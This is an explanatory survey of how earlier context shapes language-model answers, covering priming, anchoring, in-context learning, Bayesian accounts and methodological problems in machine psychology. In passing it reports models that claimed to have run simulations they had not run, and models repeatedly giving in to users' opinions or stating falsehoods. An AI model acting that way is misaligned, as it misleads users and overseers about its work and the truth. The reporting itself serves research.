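# Priming, anchoring, commitment and mental set in language models: what the human concepts predict and where they fail

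## Earlier material in human memory and in a model's context

Psychologists use the terms priming, anchoring, commitment and mental set for four ways in which earlier experience shapes later judgement. Researchers have begun to apply the same terms to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because text from earlier in a conversation can change a model's later answers in ways that resemble effects found in studies of people.

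In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a school arithmetic problem about a man who sells planks, with one fact in each message. When told that he starts with an 80-foot tree, the model treated the tree as a cylinder 10 inches across, a figure nobody had supplied, and calculated its volume as 44.2 cubic feet. He can use 80% of the tree, so the next reply reduced the volume to 35.4 cubic feet. The model then calculated 16.3 logs of 4 feet each, 81.5 planks at five planks a log, and $97.80 at $1.20 a plank. The correct answer is $96, because 80% of 80 feet is 64 feet, which makes 16 logs and 80 planks. The same model reached this answer when the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced its own earlier replies with a placeholder.

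The invented diameter did not itself cause an error, because it cancels out when one divides the usable volume by the volume of a log. Most of the error came from a mistake in the first volume, given as 44.2 instead of about 43.6, and from later replies that reused 44.2. Larger models also make this kind of error. After GPT-5.2, a leading commercial model of late 2025, had written code for one plotting method, the user asked for another, and the model kept a setting from the old method that broke the new code.

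Psychologists have four terms that might describe the tree error. Priming makes recently met words, ideas and sentence forms easier to produce or recognise. Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) summarises one account of it, in which people start from a salient value and stop adjusting too early. Commitment is the tendency to stand by an answer or choice one has already made. Mental set is the tendency to keep using a method that worked before when a better one is available.

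At least three of these labels fit the error. Later figures stayed close to the number 44.2, the model kept its assumption of a cylinder, and it kept using the volume method when dividing lengths would have been enough. When several labels fit one error this easily, none of them explains much yet. A concept from psychology is useful for models if it helps someone predict when the effect appears, what changes its size and what removes it. The general name for such effects is carryover, meaning any influence of earlier material on a later response that the later task did not call for.

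### From a conversation to the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation for the next token. The model's context is all the text available to it when it computes the next token, including its own earlier replies. How the model uses its context depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that don't change during a conversation.

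Attention is the part of a language model's computation that lets one token use information from others. At each position, an attention head assigns a share to every position up to that point, with the shares adding up to one, and mixes information from those positions in those proportions. The shares depend on both the head's training and the tokens in the context. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied models with between 48 and 1,200 heads each, arranged in layers that each pass their results to the next. This calculation does not require an older token to count for less than a recent one, although trained models often favour some positions over others.

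Developers turn such a predictor into a chat assistant by training it further to follow requests in a chat format. The result is called an instruction-tuned model. The model receives the conversation as one text, with markers that assign each passage to a role. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds the person's messages, and the assistant role holds the model's replies.

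Each time a program requests a reply, the model computes it from the input text alone. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the API as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI's *conversation state* describes text generation requests the same way. OpenAI can also store the history for the developer, but the model still receives the earlier tokens as input, and the developer still pays for them.

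A model therefore does not remember writing a reply. Its context contains a passage marked as the assistant's, and Anthropic tells developers that they may write such passages themselves. Experimenters often do this. For example, Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, switched one word in the model's earlier turn between Yes and No and measured the shift in its next answer. Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with filler text of the same length, and in one response the model apologised for its earlier "unrelated garbage text".

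That replacement was a control. A judge model had flagged harmful carryover from earlier replies in 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. The researchers reran 96 of the flagged cases with the filler in place, and the judge found the problem in none of them. Rerunning the cases might have removed the problem from some of them anyway, but its absence from all 96 suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused it, rather than the length of the conversation.

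Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, put the dependence on history into symbols. Write h for the history, u for the newest message and r for a reply. The model's probabilities then have the form P(r | u, h), the probability of r given both. If the history concerns one task and the newest message a quite different one, the history should ideally make no difference:

P(r | u, h) = P(r | u)

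Carryover appears as a difference between a model's accuracy with and without earlier turns, and it can help or hurt. After six turns of summarising news, GPT-4's accuracy on abstract algebra questions was about 8% lower than with no history, and that of the much smaller Mistral-7B was about 23% lower. Six turns of judging film reviews raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 12%. The size of the effect varied so much between these 2023 models that the pair of tasks alone could not explain it.

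Most of the influence that earlier messages have on a model's answer is wanted. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, gave gpt-5.4-mini the last message of 180 real conversations, once with all the earlier messages and once alone. A second model rated the two answers as different enough to change what the user would do in an estimated 44.7% of cases. The answer with the full history was more satisfactory in 36.2% of cases and less satisfactory in 6.0%.

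### In-context learning and induction heads

A model can pick up a task or pattern from examples in its context without any change in its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if the context contains several English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word, the most likely continuation is the French for that word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures in-context learning more broadly, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

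They also studied a circuit that explains the simplest kind of in-context learning, the continuation of a sequence that has occurred before. In their example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", two attention heads in different layers together predict "sat".

1. The head in the lower layer copies into each token some information about the token just before it. The word "sat" now carries a trace of "cat".
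2. When the computation reaches the second "cat", the head in the higher layer, the induction head, searches for a position that carries a trace of "cat". It finds "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.
3. Once "sat" is in place, the same search leads to "on", and so on to the end of the sentence.

Induction heads lead the model to predict B after the sequence A B … A. This works for any A and B, so the model predicts "tol" after "zib tol kaf zib", even though it is very unlikely to have learned that pair in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that ordinary attention heads acquire this behaviour during standard training, without being designed for it, and that the behaviour requires two layers because B and the second A initially share no information.

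How much in-context learning depends on this circuit is less clear than it seemed in 2022. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of it in models of every size, though their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Yin and Steinhardt tested the idea in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights by effectively switching off chosen heads, replacing their output with an average value. Accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples depended mainly on a different group, function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task as a whole, such as "translate into French". In models with more than a billion weights, switching off induction heads while sparing the leading function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as switching off heads at random.

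Induction heads mattered more on the other measure, which is how much prediction improves between the 50th and the 500th token. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in roles and finds that removing induction heads does more harm towards the end of a text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still calls the circuit "a central copying mechanism".

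Models can copy the meaning of earlier text without repeating its exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a further set of induction heads that copy whole words and their meanings. When the researchers switched off the token-copying heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Earlier text can return as the same tokens, as the same meaning in other words or as the same task, and a figure like 44.2 could pass from one reply to the next in more than one of these ways.

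### Human memory and human motives

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) uses a memory test from psychology to compare this kind of retrieval with human recall. After recalling one word from a list, people tend to recall its neighbours next. This tendency weakens gradually with distance in both directions and slightly favours words that came later. Psychologists commonly model it with a gradually decaying trace of the recent past. The researchers gave models 500 common words in random order and then repeated one from the middle.

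Instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave their highest probability to the word directly after the repeated one, and the probabilities did not taper off gradually on either side of it. Llama's probabilities were almost flat. For Qwen, the probability of that next word was 0.42% with one induction head switched off and 0.02% with a hundred switched off. The sharp peak looks much more like a lookup than a fading memory trace, though all of these models had 7 to 9 billion weights and lists of random words are very different from conversation.

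Even in people, researchers disagree about whether memories fade. *Survival of the Fittest* distinguishes decay, the gradual loss of a memory through disuse, from interference, in which other mental activity competes with the memory, most strongly when the material is similar. In a classic experiment by Jenkins and Dallenbach, described in *Visual memory*, students who slept after learning forgot nothing further once they were asleep, while students who stayed awake went on forgetting. This result favours interference. The argument continues for working memory, the short-term store people use while doing a task. According to *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference*, both camps accept interference but disagree about whether decay exists at all.

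Text in a model's context does not decay. It stays exact until it drops out, either because the conversation outgrows the context window (the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one request) or because the software replaces older messages with a summary. But earlier text can interfere with the recall of later text. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of values in which later entries replaced earlier ones, then asked for the latest. *Learning to Forget* (2026) recounts that the models kept returning overwritten values, and that an instruction to ignore the old values helped only marginally. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) describes a similar problem in open models that acknowledge a change of subject but still carry unrelated context across it.

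In an experiment included in the review *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, telling people to forget something reduced interference in their working memory. But a person cannot undo having heard a number, whereas a developer can delete a message so that the next call starts without it. The deletion must cover every message that carries the error. Deleting only the reply containing 44.2 would have left 35.4 in the next one, and the error would have remained.

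People also have motives for sticking to what they said before, such as a wish to appear consistent. Earlier text can affect a model's output without any such motive. No instruction in Armstrong's conversations told the models to be consistent with their earlier answers, yet their answers still shifted. The human account may still predict some model behavior, because models learn from text written by people who had these motives, and training may have passed on their habits of speech without the motives behind them. Experiments can test how well it predicts by checking whether an effect changes with the audience or the stakes, as it should if it depends on a motive, or with the text, as it should if it comes from continuing that text.

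### Context, weights and saved notes

In-context persistence is carryover from text still in the context. It is easy to confuse with a habit stored in the weights. After "blue", a model is more likely to produce "sky" because of what it learned in training, whatever else the conversation contains. Bajaj and colleagues had to average over 5,000 shuffled word lists to cancel such associations. A habit in the weights also appears in a fresh call with an empty history, and deleting messages does not remove it.

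Saved memory, a product feature, complicates the test. OpenAI offers developers conversation records that last across sessions and devices, and Huang and colleagues mention a growing set of tools that keep notes in external files. Such notes don't change the model's weights, but they affect a reply when software puts them back into the context, so a conversation that looks new to the user may not start empty. Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. With some of OpenAI's models, reasoning from earlier turns can also return to the context in encrypted form, which the user cannot read.

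To show that the context caused an effect, an experimenter has to keep the model and the final message fixed and change only what came before. Some studies of persistence lack this control. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations and marked each reply for one of three behaviours: refusing a request, giving in to the user's opinion, or stating something false. They then added the probability that a behaviour present in one reply recurs in the next to the probability that an absent behaviour stays absent. If each reply were independent of the one before, the sum would be 1. For three open models it averaged 1.31, with refusal near 1.6 and false statements near 1.1. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely the same pattern.

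However, the conversations placed similar questions next to each other, and a model can refuse two similar requests because of its weights alone, without being influenced by its earlier reply. The effect weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions, but this would be expected under either explanation.

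## When using earlier context is sound inference and when it is bias

An experiment that changes only the earlier text can show that the text altered the answer, but not that the change was a mistake. People usually put text into a conversation because it bears on what comes next, so a model that ignored everything before the newest message would avoid carryover but be useless for most conversations. Calling carryover a bias therefore requires a standard for how much the earlier text should affect the answer.

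Bayes' rule supplies a standard. It takes the probability of each possibility, multiplies it by how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose someone has to estimate how many people work at a company. Their prior, meaning their belief before the evidence, is a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 40, so about two thirds of the probability lies between 60 and 140. An old message about the company mentions the number 200. They treat it as a signal whose errors also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 80. Bayes' rule then gives the signal this weight:

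weight = prior variance / (prior variance + signal variance) = 40² / (40² + 80²) = 1,600 / 8,000 = 0.2

The estimate moves a fifth of the way from 100 to 200, to 120. It should move further for someone with a vaguer prior. With a prior standard deviation of 80, the weight is 6,400 / 12,800 = 0.5 and the estimate is 150.

Now suppose that 200 came from a random number generator. The generator was equally likely to produce 200 whether the company has 50 employees or 500, so the number should leave the prior unchanged and get zero weight, however vague the prior is.

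The size of a shift therefore doesn't reliably show whether it is a bias. If the old message had mentioned 50 instead of 200, the first estimator would have answered 90 instead of 120. The answers differ by 30 and the numbers by 150, and researchers call the ratio of these differences, here 0.2, the anchoring index. An index of 0.2 is correct for the old message but too high for the random number. A random number should not shift an estimate that much even when confidence is low, but *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models with low confidence remain susceptible to anchors even when they are accurate.

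Repetition also weakens the defence. If a model's reply quotes the 200, the number appears twice in the context but is still one piece of evidence. The first update reduces the variance from 1,600 to 1,280, so counting the number again as an independent signal would give it a weight of one sixth and raise the estimate from 120 to about 133. A model's own earlier calculation can save it work, but it adds no new evidence about the company. The user's wishes add none either. *Position* (2026) describes research in which models' stated beliefs departed systematically from Bayesian benchmarks when experimenters manipulated the user's preferences.

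### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that ordinary training can lead a model to do something like this calculation. In the paper's example, the context states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave its highest probability to "Polish".

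Their explanation starts from the fact that documents hang together. A short biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that predicts such text well has to infer from the opening what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a concept. The prediction is then an average over concepts:

P(next word | context) = sum over concepts of P(next word | concept, context) × P(concept | context)

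Each example changes the weights in the average. If each name-nationality pair is ten times as likely under the intended concept as under its closest rival, three pairs multiply the odds in favour of the intended concept by 1,000. On this view, the model picks out a pattern it acquired in training rather than learning a new one.

A list of such pairs is strange text, since no biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the predictor still settles on the best answer as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the abrupt jumps between examples take away. The proof assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly and that the text included the intended concept. It also assumes that the text was generated by hidden Markov models, simple processes that move between hidden states and produce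 a token at each step. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

Even if the account were exactly right, it would not show that models are unbiased, because the inference concerns what text comes next, and a model can predict text well while giving a biased answer about the world. If large numbers tend to follow other large numbers in human writing, a good predictor of text will give a higher estimate after a large random number. Similarly, once a reply has treated a tree as a cylinder, text that keeps this assumption is a likely continuation, even if it gives a poor answer to the user's question about planks.

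Critics also doubt that models are consistent enough to count as Bayesian. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a requirement for data whose order carries no information: adding data a learner has made up should not, on average, change its predictions. If two of the first three patients in a medical trial recovered, and every recovery rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next patient recovers is 60%. Inventing a fourth patient who recovers raises that probability to 67%, and inventing one who doesn't lowers it to 50%. A consistent model invents a recovery 60% of the time, so its average prediction stays at 60% (0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 50%).

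Falck and colleagues gave models 50 outcomes resembling coin flips and let them continue the series. When the models generated 25 more outcomes, most stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference, though GPT-4 often did not. When they generated 100, more of them drifted out of that range. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short continuations. The models tested, which also included Llama 2 and Mistral, date from 2023 or earlier. These failures matter for carryover because they mean a model's own output can shift its later predictions even when that output contains no new information.

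Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail such tests but prefer to measure how much the failures worsen predictions. Recording a fair coin flip takes one bit. After 256 observations, recording each flip using Qwen2.5-7B's predictions took 0.020 bits more than using Bayesian predictions, and using the 14-billion-weight version's predictions took 0.011 bits more. The researchers had mixed in a small uniform probability so that no outcome received zero. The models' predictions were also closer to Bayes' rule than to the raw frequencies, especially when there were few observations.

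The two groups largely agree on the facts, and which standard to prefer depends on the purpose. Someone who wants good predictions on average may not mind an extra fiftieth of a bit. But in a study of carryover, an answer that changes when the same examples are reordered depends partly on their position, which should not matter under Bayes' rule.

Reasoning can make models' inferences much more accurate. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had models play twenty questions about animals and identify invented proteins from simulated experiments. Five open models tested without reasoning, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 from 2026, all ended up putting over 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than a Bayesian program did. With reasoning switched on, the newer models computed almost exact probabilities for the simpler protein tasks. In harder tasks,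 where the calculations had no exact solution, some models reported simulations they had not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a tool for running Python code, ran a real simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

The protein tasks, however, told the models what counted as evidence and how strong it was, information that doesn't come with a stray number in a conversation. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) also reports weaker results. Large models' beliefs correlated only moderately with approximate Bayesian beliefs, and still departed from them when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule.

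In another of Filbry and colleagues' experiments, earlier answers helped models stay consistent. They asked models for the probabilities of related events and looked for contradictions. A film, for example, can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%. When each question had its own conversation, models broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios in almost every comparison. When the questions shared a conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. Consistency with an earlier answer is useful if that answer was reasonable, but later answers that are consistent with a wrong one can be wrong too.

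### Four tests of a borrowed concept

Bayes' rule can help to identify a mistake, but it does not establish that the mistake is the one psychologists have described in people. A term such as anchoring brings with it decades of findings about when the human effect grows, shrinks and disappears. Anyone who wants to use those findings to predict a model's behaviour should check four things:

1. The same effect appears.
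2. The same conditions strengthen or weaken it.
3. The same process produces it.
4. The same remedy removes it.

A person and a model can show the same effect through different processes, so the same remedy may not work for both. Suppose both answer 120 after seeing 200. The person may have started from 200 and stopped adjusting too early, in which case more time to think might help. The model may have used 200 as evidence about the answer, or 120 may just be likely text after 200. Telling the model that 200 was random should help in the first case but may not in the second.

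*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports a close match between people and models that did not hold when the wording changed. People and four models rated how ethical 30 actions were, from −4 to +4. With the original wording, the average ratings of people and models correlated at 0.97 or higher. The researchers then changed a few words to alter the meaning. People disapproved of closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in (−2.4), but mildly approved when the neighbour became an elderly mosquito (+1.2). GPT-4o-mini's rating changed only slightly, from −3.5 to −3.3.

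Across all 30 items, the old and new ratings correlated at 0.54 in people and 0.99 in GPT-4o-mini. Correlations between people and models on the new items ranged from 0.46 to 0.64. Llama 3.1's ratings changed more in response to the new meanings than the GPT models' ratings did, though often in different ways from people's. The newest of these models came out in 2024 or is a version of one that did, so the result may not hold for current models.

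*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports a similar result from a broader comparison. In a replication of dozens of psychological experiments, GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. An interaction means that one condition changes the size of another condition's effect, and researchers need to know this to predict when carryover will be strong. Interactions may be less reliable in the human studies too, so the gap may not be entirely due to the model.

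Behaviour alone rarely shows which process produced it, and *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) warns against treating similar behaviour as evidence of equivalent processes. With a model, researchers can also use activation patching, in which they copy internal values from one run into another and check whether the effect moves with them. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) recommends combining methods of this kind with behavioural experiments. If the processes differ, a human concept can still predict a model's behaviour well, but there is less reason to trust its predictions about untested conditions.

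In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) studied cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel at holding conflicting beliefs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the scenarios, three other models answered them, and Llama 3.1 405B scored the answers for contradictions and elaborate justifications. Kundu and Goswami concluded from the resemblance between outputs that such behaviour mirrors human tendencies. But a prompt containing a contradiction can lead to a contradictory answer without any discomfort, and their scores cannot distinguish the effect of the prompt from that of discomfort.

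### Memorised stimuli, wording and effect sizes

It is hard even to establish that a model shows the same effect as people, because many classic experiments are in the training data, often with their results and an explanation. The Sally-Anne task, for example, tests whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. A model may have learned the answer along with the story. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes models that pass this task but fail when researchers subtly rephrase or translate the scenario.

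Memorisation can distort a study of bias in either direction. A model may repeat a famous human error because its training text reported it, or avoid the error because the text explained it. To test for this, researchers can write new items with the same structure and compare the results with those from the classic items. If the effect appears only with the classic items, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

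New items can introduce wording effects. A model's answer should stay the same when a rewording keeps the meaning, and it should be able to change when the meaning changes. Models have failed in both ways, as the rephrased false-belief tasks and the mosquito example show. Some even endorse both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". Jung, Lutz and colleagues, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and found only moderate reliability when they varied the items and prompts. Before psychologists use a test on a new group of people, they check for measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in that group. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that researchers can't assume this when they move a test from people to models. A result from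 a single prompt is therefore weak evidence, and a careful study reports how much the effect varies across several wordings.

The size of an effect is harder still to compare. Psychologists often report Cohen's d:

d = (mean in one condition − mean in the other) / standard deviation within the conditions

In a human experiment, the standard deviation mainly reflects differences between people. When a researcher asks one model the same question many times, the standard deviation reflects randomness in token sampling. Because d is measured in standard deviations, its values for humans and models are in different units.

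Schröder and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison between the original and new versions of an action. In one original, a man stopped his wife from leaving home or interacting with others. In the new version, he stopped her from leaving earth or interacting with aliens.

| | Original rating (standard deviation) | New rating (standard deviation) | Shift | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −3.00 (1.65) | −0.06 (2.47) | 2.94 | 1.4 |
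| GPT-4o-mini | −3.98 (0.04) | −3.67 (0.22) | 0.31 | 2.0 |

The model's rating moved about a tenth as far as the average human rating, but its effect size (d) is larger because its ten answers to each version were almost identical.

Temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, can also change d, because a low temperature makes repeated answers more alike. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) ran 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology studies, on GPT-4o and three small open models. At the two lowest temperatures, it found 12 effect sizes above 4.0, the largest of them 21.6. No effect in the human project, including the original studies, exceeded 2.0. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) had earlier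 run Many Labs 2 studies on GPT-3.5 and got the same answer every time to some questions, which leaves d with a denominator of zero.

Statistical significance is not a safer guide, because it depends on the number of answers, and a researcher can easily collect a thousand answers from one model even though they don't come from a thousand independent participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that LLMs gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model.

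Comparing shifts in the original units, such as points on the rating scale, avoids the problem with d's denominator. The anchoring index also avoids it, because it divides by the gap between the anchors. Any d computed from one model's repeated answers, including those in studies of cognitive dissonance, should be reported with the raw shift.

### The dispute over machine psychology

*Machine Psychology* (2023) proposed using psychological methods to study models' behaviour because the models have millions of users and their behaviour is becoming more complex. Much of the debate since then has been about the purpose of such experiments. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) separates research that uses models as stand-ins for human participants from research that compares models with humans to understand the models.

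Schröder and colleagues object to using models as stand-ins for human participants. They argue that training teaches a model to produce text like its training text, so we can expect sensible answers to questions worded like that text, but not necessarily to questions that are similar only in meaning. Psychologists usually run experiments to study new situations, and those are the situations in which a stand-in is least reliable. They also make the practical objection that a researcher who has to check the simulation against human data could just use the human data.

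Centaur was a strong candidate to stand in for human participants. Its developers trained Llama 3.1 70B further on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments, and claimed that the new model could simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language. On the reworded moral items, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.61, about the same as the original Llama model's 0.64.

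Some evidence supports more limited uses. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes two large comparisons in which effect sizes from models and people correlated at about 0.85 and 0.5, although the models overestimated the effects. Saynova and colleagues suggest using models to choose which published findings to test again on people. In their best usable setting, Mistral 7B reproduced 71% of the findings that had replicated in people, and 83% of the findings it reproduced had replicated in people. These figures come from only 11 studies. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues that models can serve as simulators that complement human participants but cannot replace them.

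Most of these objections are weaker when researchers are studying the model itself. A model that misses the difference between a neighbour and a mosquito fails as a stand-in for people. But for someone studying GPT-4o-mini, the same result suggests that its moral ratings followed familiar wording more closely than meaning, and they can then test whether its other judgements do the same.

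## Priming: recent words and sentence forms

Priming occurs when reading or hearing one item (the prime) changes a person's response to a later item (the target). In semantic priming, the two items are related in meaning. For example, people recognise "nurse" as a word faster if they have just read "doctor". In structural priming, the items share a sentence form. English has two ways to describe a gift, the double-object form ("The woman gave the man the book") and the prepositional form ("The woman gave the book to the man"). Someone who has just read or heard one form is more likely to use it in their next description, even with different words. The psychologist Kathryn Bock established the standard experiment in 1986, and many later experiments have found the same effect.

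Social priming is the much bolder claim that passing exposure to a word or object changes how people behave or what they value. In its best-known experiment, published in 1996, students walked down a corridor more slowly after unscrambling sentences that contained words associated with old age. In 2012, a team that timed the walk with infrared sensors could not reproduce the result, and found slower walking only when the experimenters expected it. In 2014, the first Many Labs project retested 13 published effects with 36 groups of participants. The two that clearly failed to replicate were both social priming effects, one using pictures of money and the other the American flag.

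This mixed record matters when the word "priming" is applied to language models. Strong evidence for structural priming does not support a claim that a stray word in a prompt changes a model's politics or generosity. The famous social priming results also make poor benchmarks, because a model that has memorised the corridor experiment would reproduce the published result rather than how people behave.

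### Measuring priming in a model

A model has no reaction time to compare with a person's, but researchers can read off the probability it gives to a sentence. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, defined a measure that several later studies adopted:

priming effect = log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | non-matching prime)

Suppose a target sentence has probability 0.02 after a prime in the same form and 0.01 after a prime in the other form. With natural logarithms, the priming score is −3.91 − (−4.61), or about 0.69. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so any doubling gives 0.69. This is useful because a whole sentence has an average probability of only about 10⁻¹⁸ in these materials. A score of zero means that the prime's form made no difference, and a negative score means that the non-matching prime helped more.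 Because both terms concern the same target, the score does not depend on how common the target's words are.

Sinclair and colleagues used templates to build about 1.3 million pairs of sentences, each with a prime and a target. For example, the target "The professor sent the tea to the band" could follow a prime in the same prepositional form, "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", or one in the double-object form, "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". In the main set, the prime and target shared no nouns or verbs and avoided words that people associate with each other, so almost nothing but the form could carry over. They tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, and several related models. Only the two largest versions of GPT-2 showed positive effects for all four forms tested: prepositional, double-object, active and passive. In GPT-2 Large, the smaller of the two, the target was more probable after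 the matching prime than after the other prime for 65% of prepositional targets, 72% of double-object targets, 61% of active targets and 81% of passive targets. If the prime's form had no effect, each figure would be about 50%.

The priming effect also depended on meaning more than it does in people. Nonsense sentences prime people about as well as sensible ones. When Sinclair and colleagues used primes such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", GPT-2 Large's priming effect turned negative for active and prepositional targets and shrank for passive and double-object targets.

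Chat models also showed priming in the text they wrote. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) ran 12 language experiments on ChatGPT, in versions from winter 2022–23, and on Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion weights. In the structural experiment, each model completed an opening such as "The racing driver gave the torn overall", which invites the prepositional form, and then completed "The patient showed". ChatGPT used the prepositional form in 71% of second completions when it had used that form in the first, and in 58% when it had used the double object. For Vicuna the figures were 81% and 51%.

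Another of these experiments tested ambiguous words such as "post", which can mean mail or a job. The models first read a set of sentences, some of which used an ambiguous word in one of its senses, and later gave a word they associated with it. After such a sentence, 53% of ChatGPT's associations fitted the sense it had read, compared with 33% without one. When the sentence used a synonym instead ("The man accepted the job"), the figure was 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase over 33%. So most of the effect came from reading the word itself in that sense rather than from the topic.

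### Shared words and rare forms

In people, structural priming is stronger when the prime and target share a verb, an effect psychologists call the lexical boost. Repeating the subject does not produce the boost, and repeating small grammatical words such as "to" does not appear to matter. If models worked the same way, repeated verbs would strengthen priming far more than repeated prepositions.

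Priming was stronger with a shared verb in both of Cai and colleagues' chat models and in GPT-2 Large. But in GPT-2 Large, repeating function words gave the biggest boost for active and double-object targets. Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, found the same sensitivity to repeated function words in larger models from 2023, including 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Repeated prepositions were among the strongest predictors of priming.

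They also split the score into contributions from each word of the target. Repeated nouns raised the score only at the nouns themselves, which looks more like copying words, as induction heads do, than like a stronger prediction of the sentence form. A repeated verb also made the right kind of noun more likely after it, a person in the double-object form and a thing in the prepositional form. When a study lets words repeat, what it reports as structural priming can therefore be partly word repetition. Shared words cannot explain the whole effect, though, because it also appears in pairs without them. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) also reports it between sentences in different languages.

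Rarer forms prime people more strongly, a pattern called the inverse frequency effect. In English, "give" occurs more often with the double object, so a prepositional sentence with "give" should prime more strongly than a double-object one. Jumelet and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Primes that a model considered less probable had larger effects, and a verb that favoured one form primed more strongly when it appeared in the other.

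The prepositional form usually shows more priming in people, but the double-object form showed more in the models. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is the rule that the rarer form primes more. Some studies of American English find that speakers use the double object about twice as often as the prepositional form, whereas most verbs in the models favoured the prepositional form. Applying the rule to the models' own measured preferences correctly predicts which form primes more, whereas copying the direction of the human result would have given the wrong prediction.

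The asymmetry was large. Depending on the model, only 26% to 38% of items showed positive priming for both gift forms, and the scores for the two forms correlated at −0.72 to −0.77. Part of this negative correlation comes from how the scores are calculated. The two versions of a target begin with the same words, such as "The girl gave the". If a prepositional prime makes those words more likely, it raises the score for the prepositional target and lowers the score for the double-object one. When Jumelet and colleagues scored targets only from the first word that differed, the correlation in the chat version of Llama 2 weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

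### Newer models and open-ended text

Most of these studies scored sentences that the researchers had written. When a model writes freely, most of its possible continuations use neither gift form. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) let seven base models, which had no chat training, finish sentences such as "The student sent the". The models had between 1.7 and 9 billion weights and included Qwen3, from 2025. Each form was more common after a matching prime than after a prime in the other form, an unrelated sentence or no prime.

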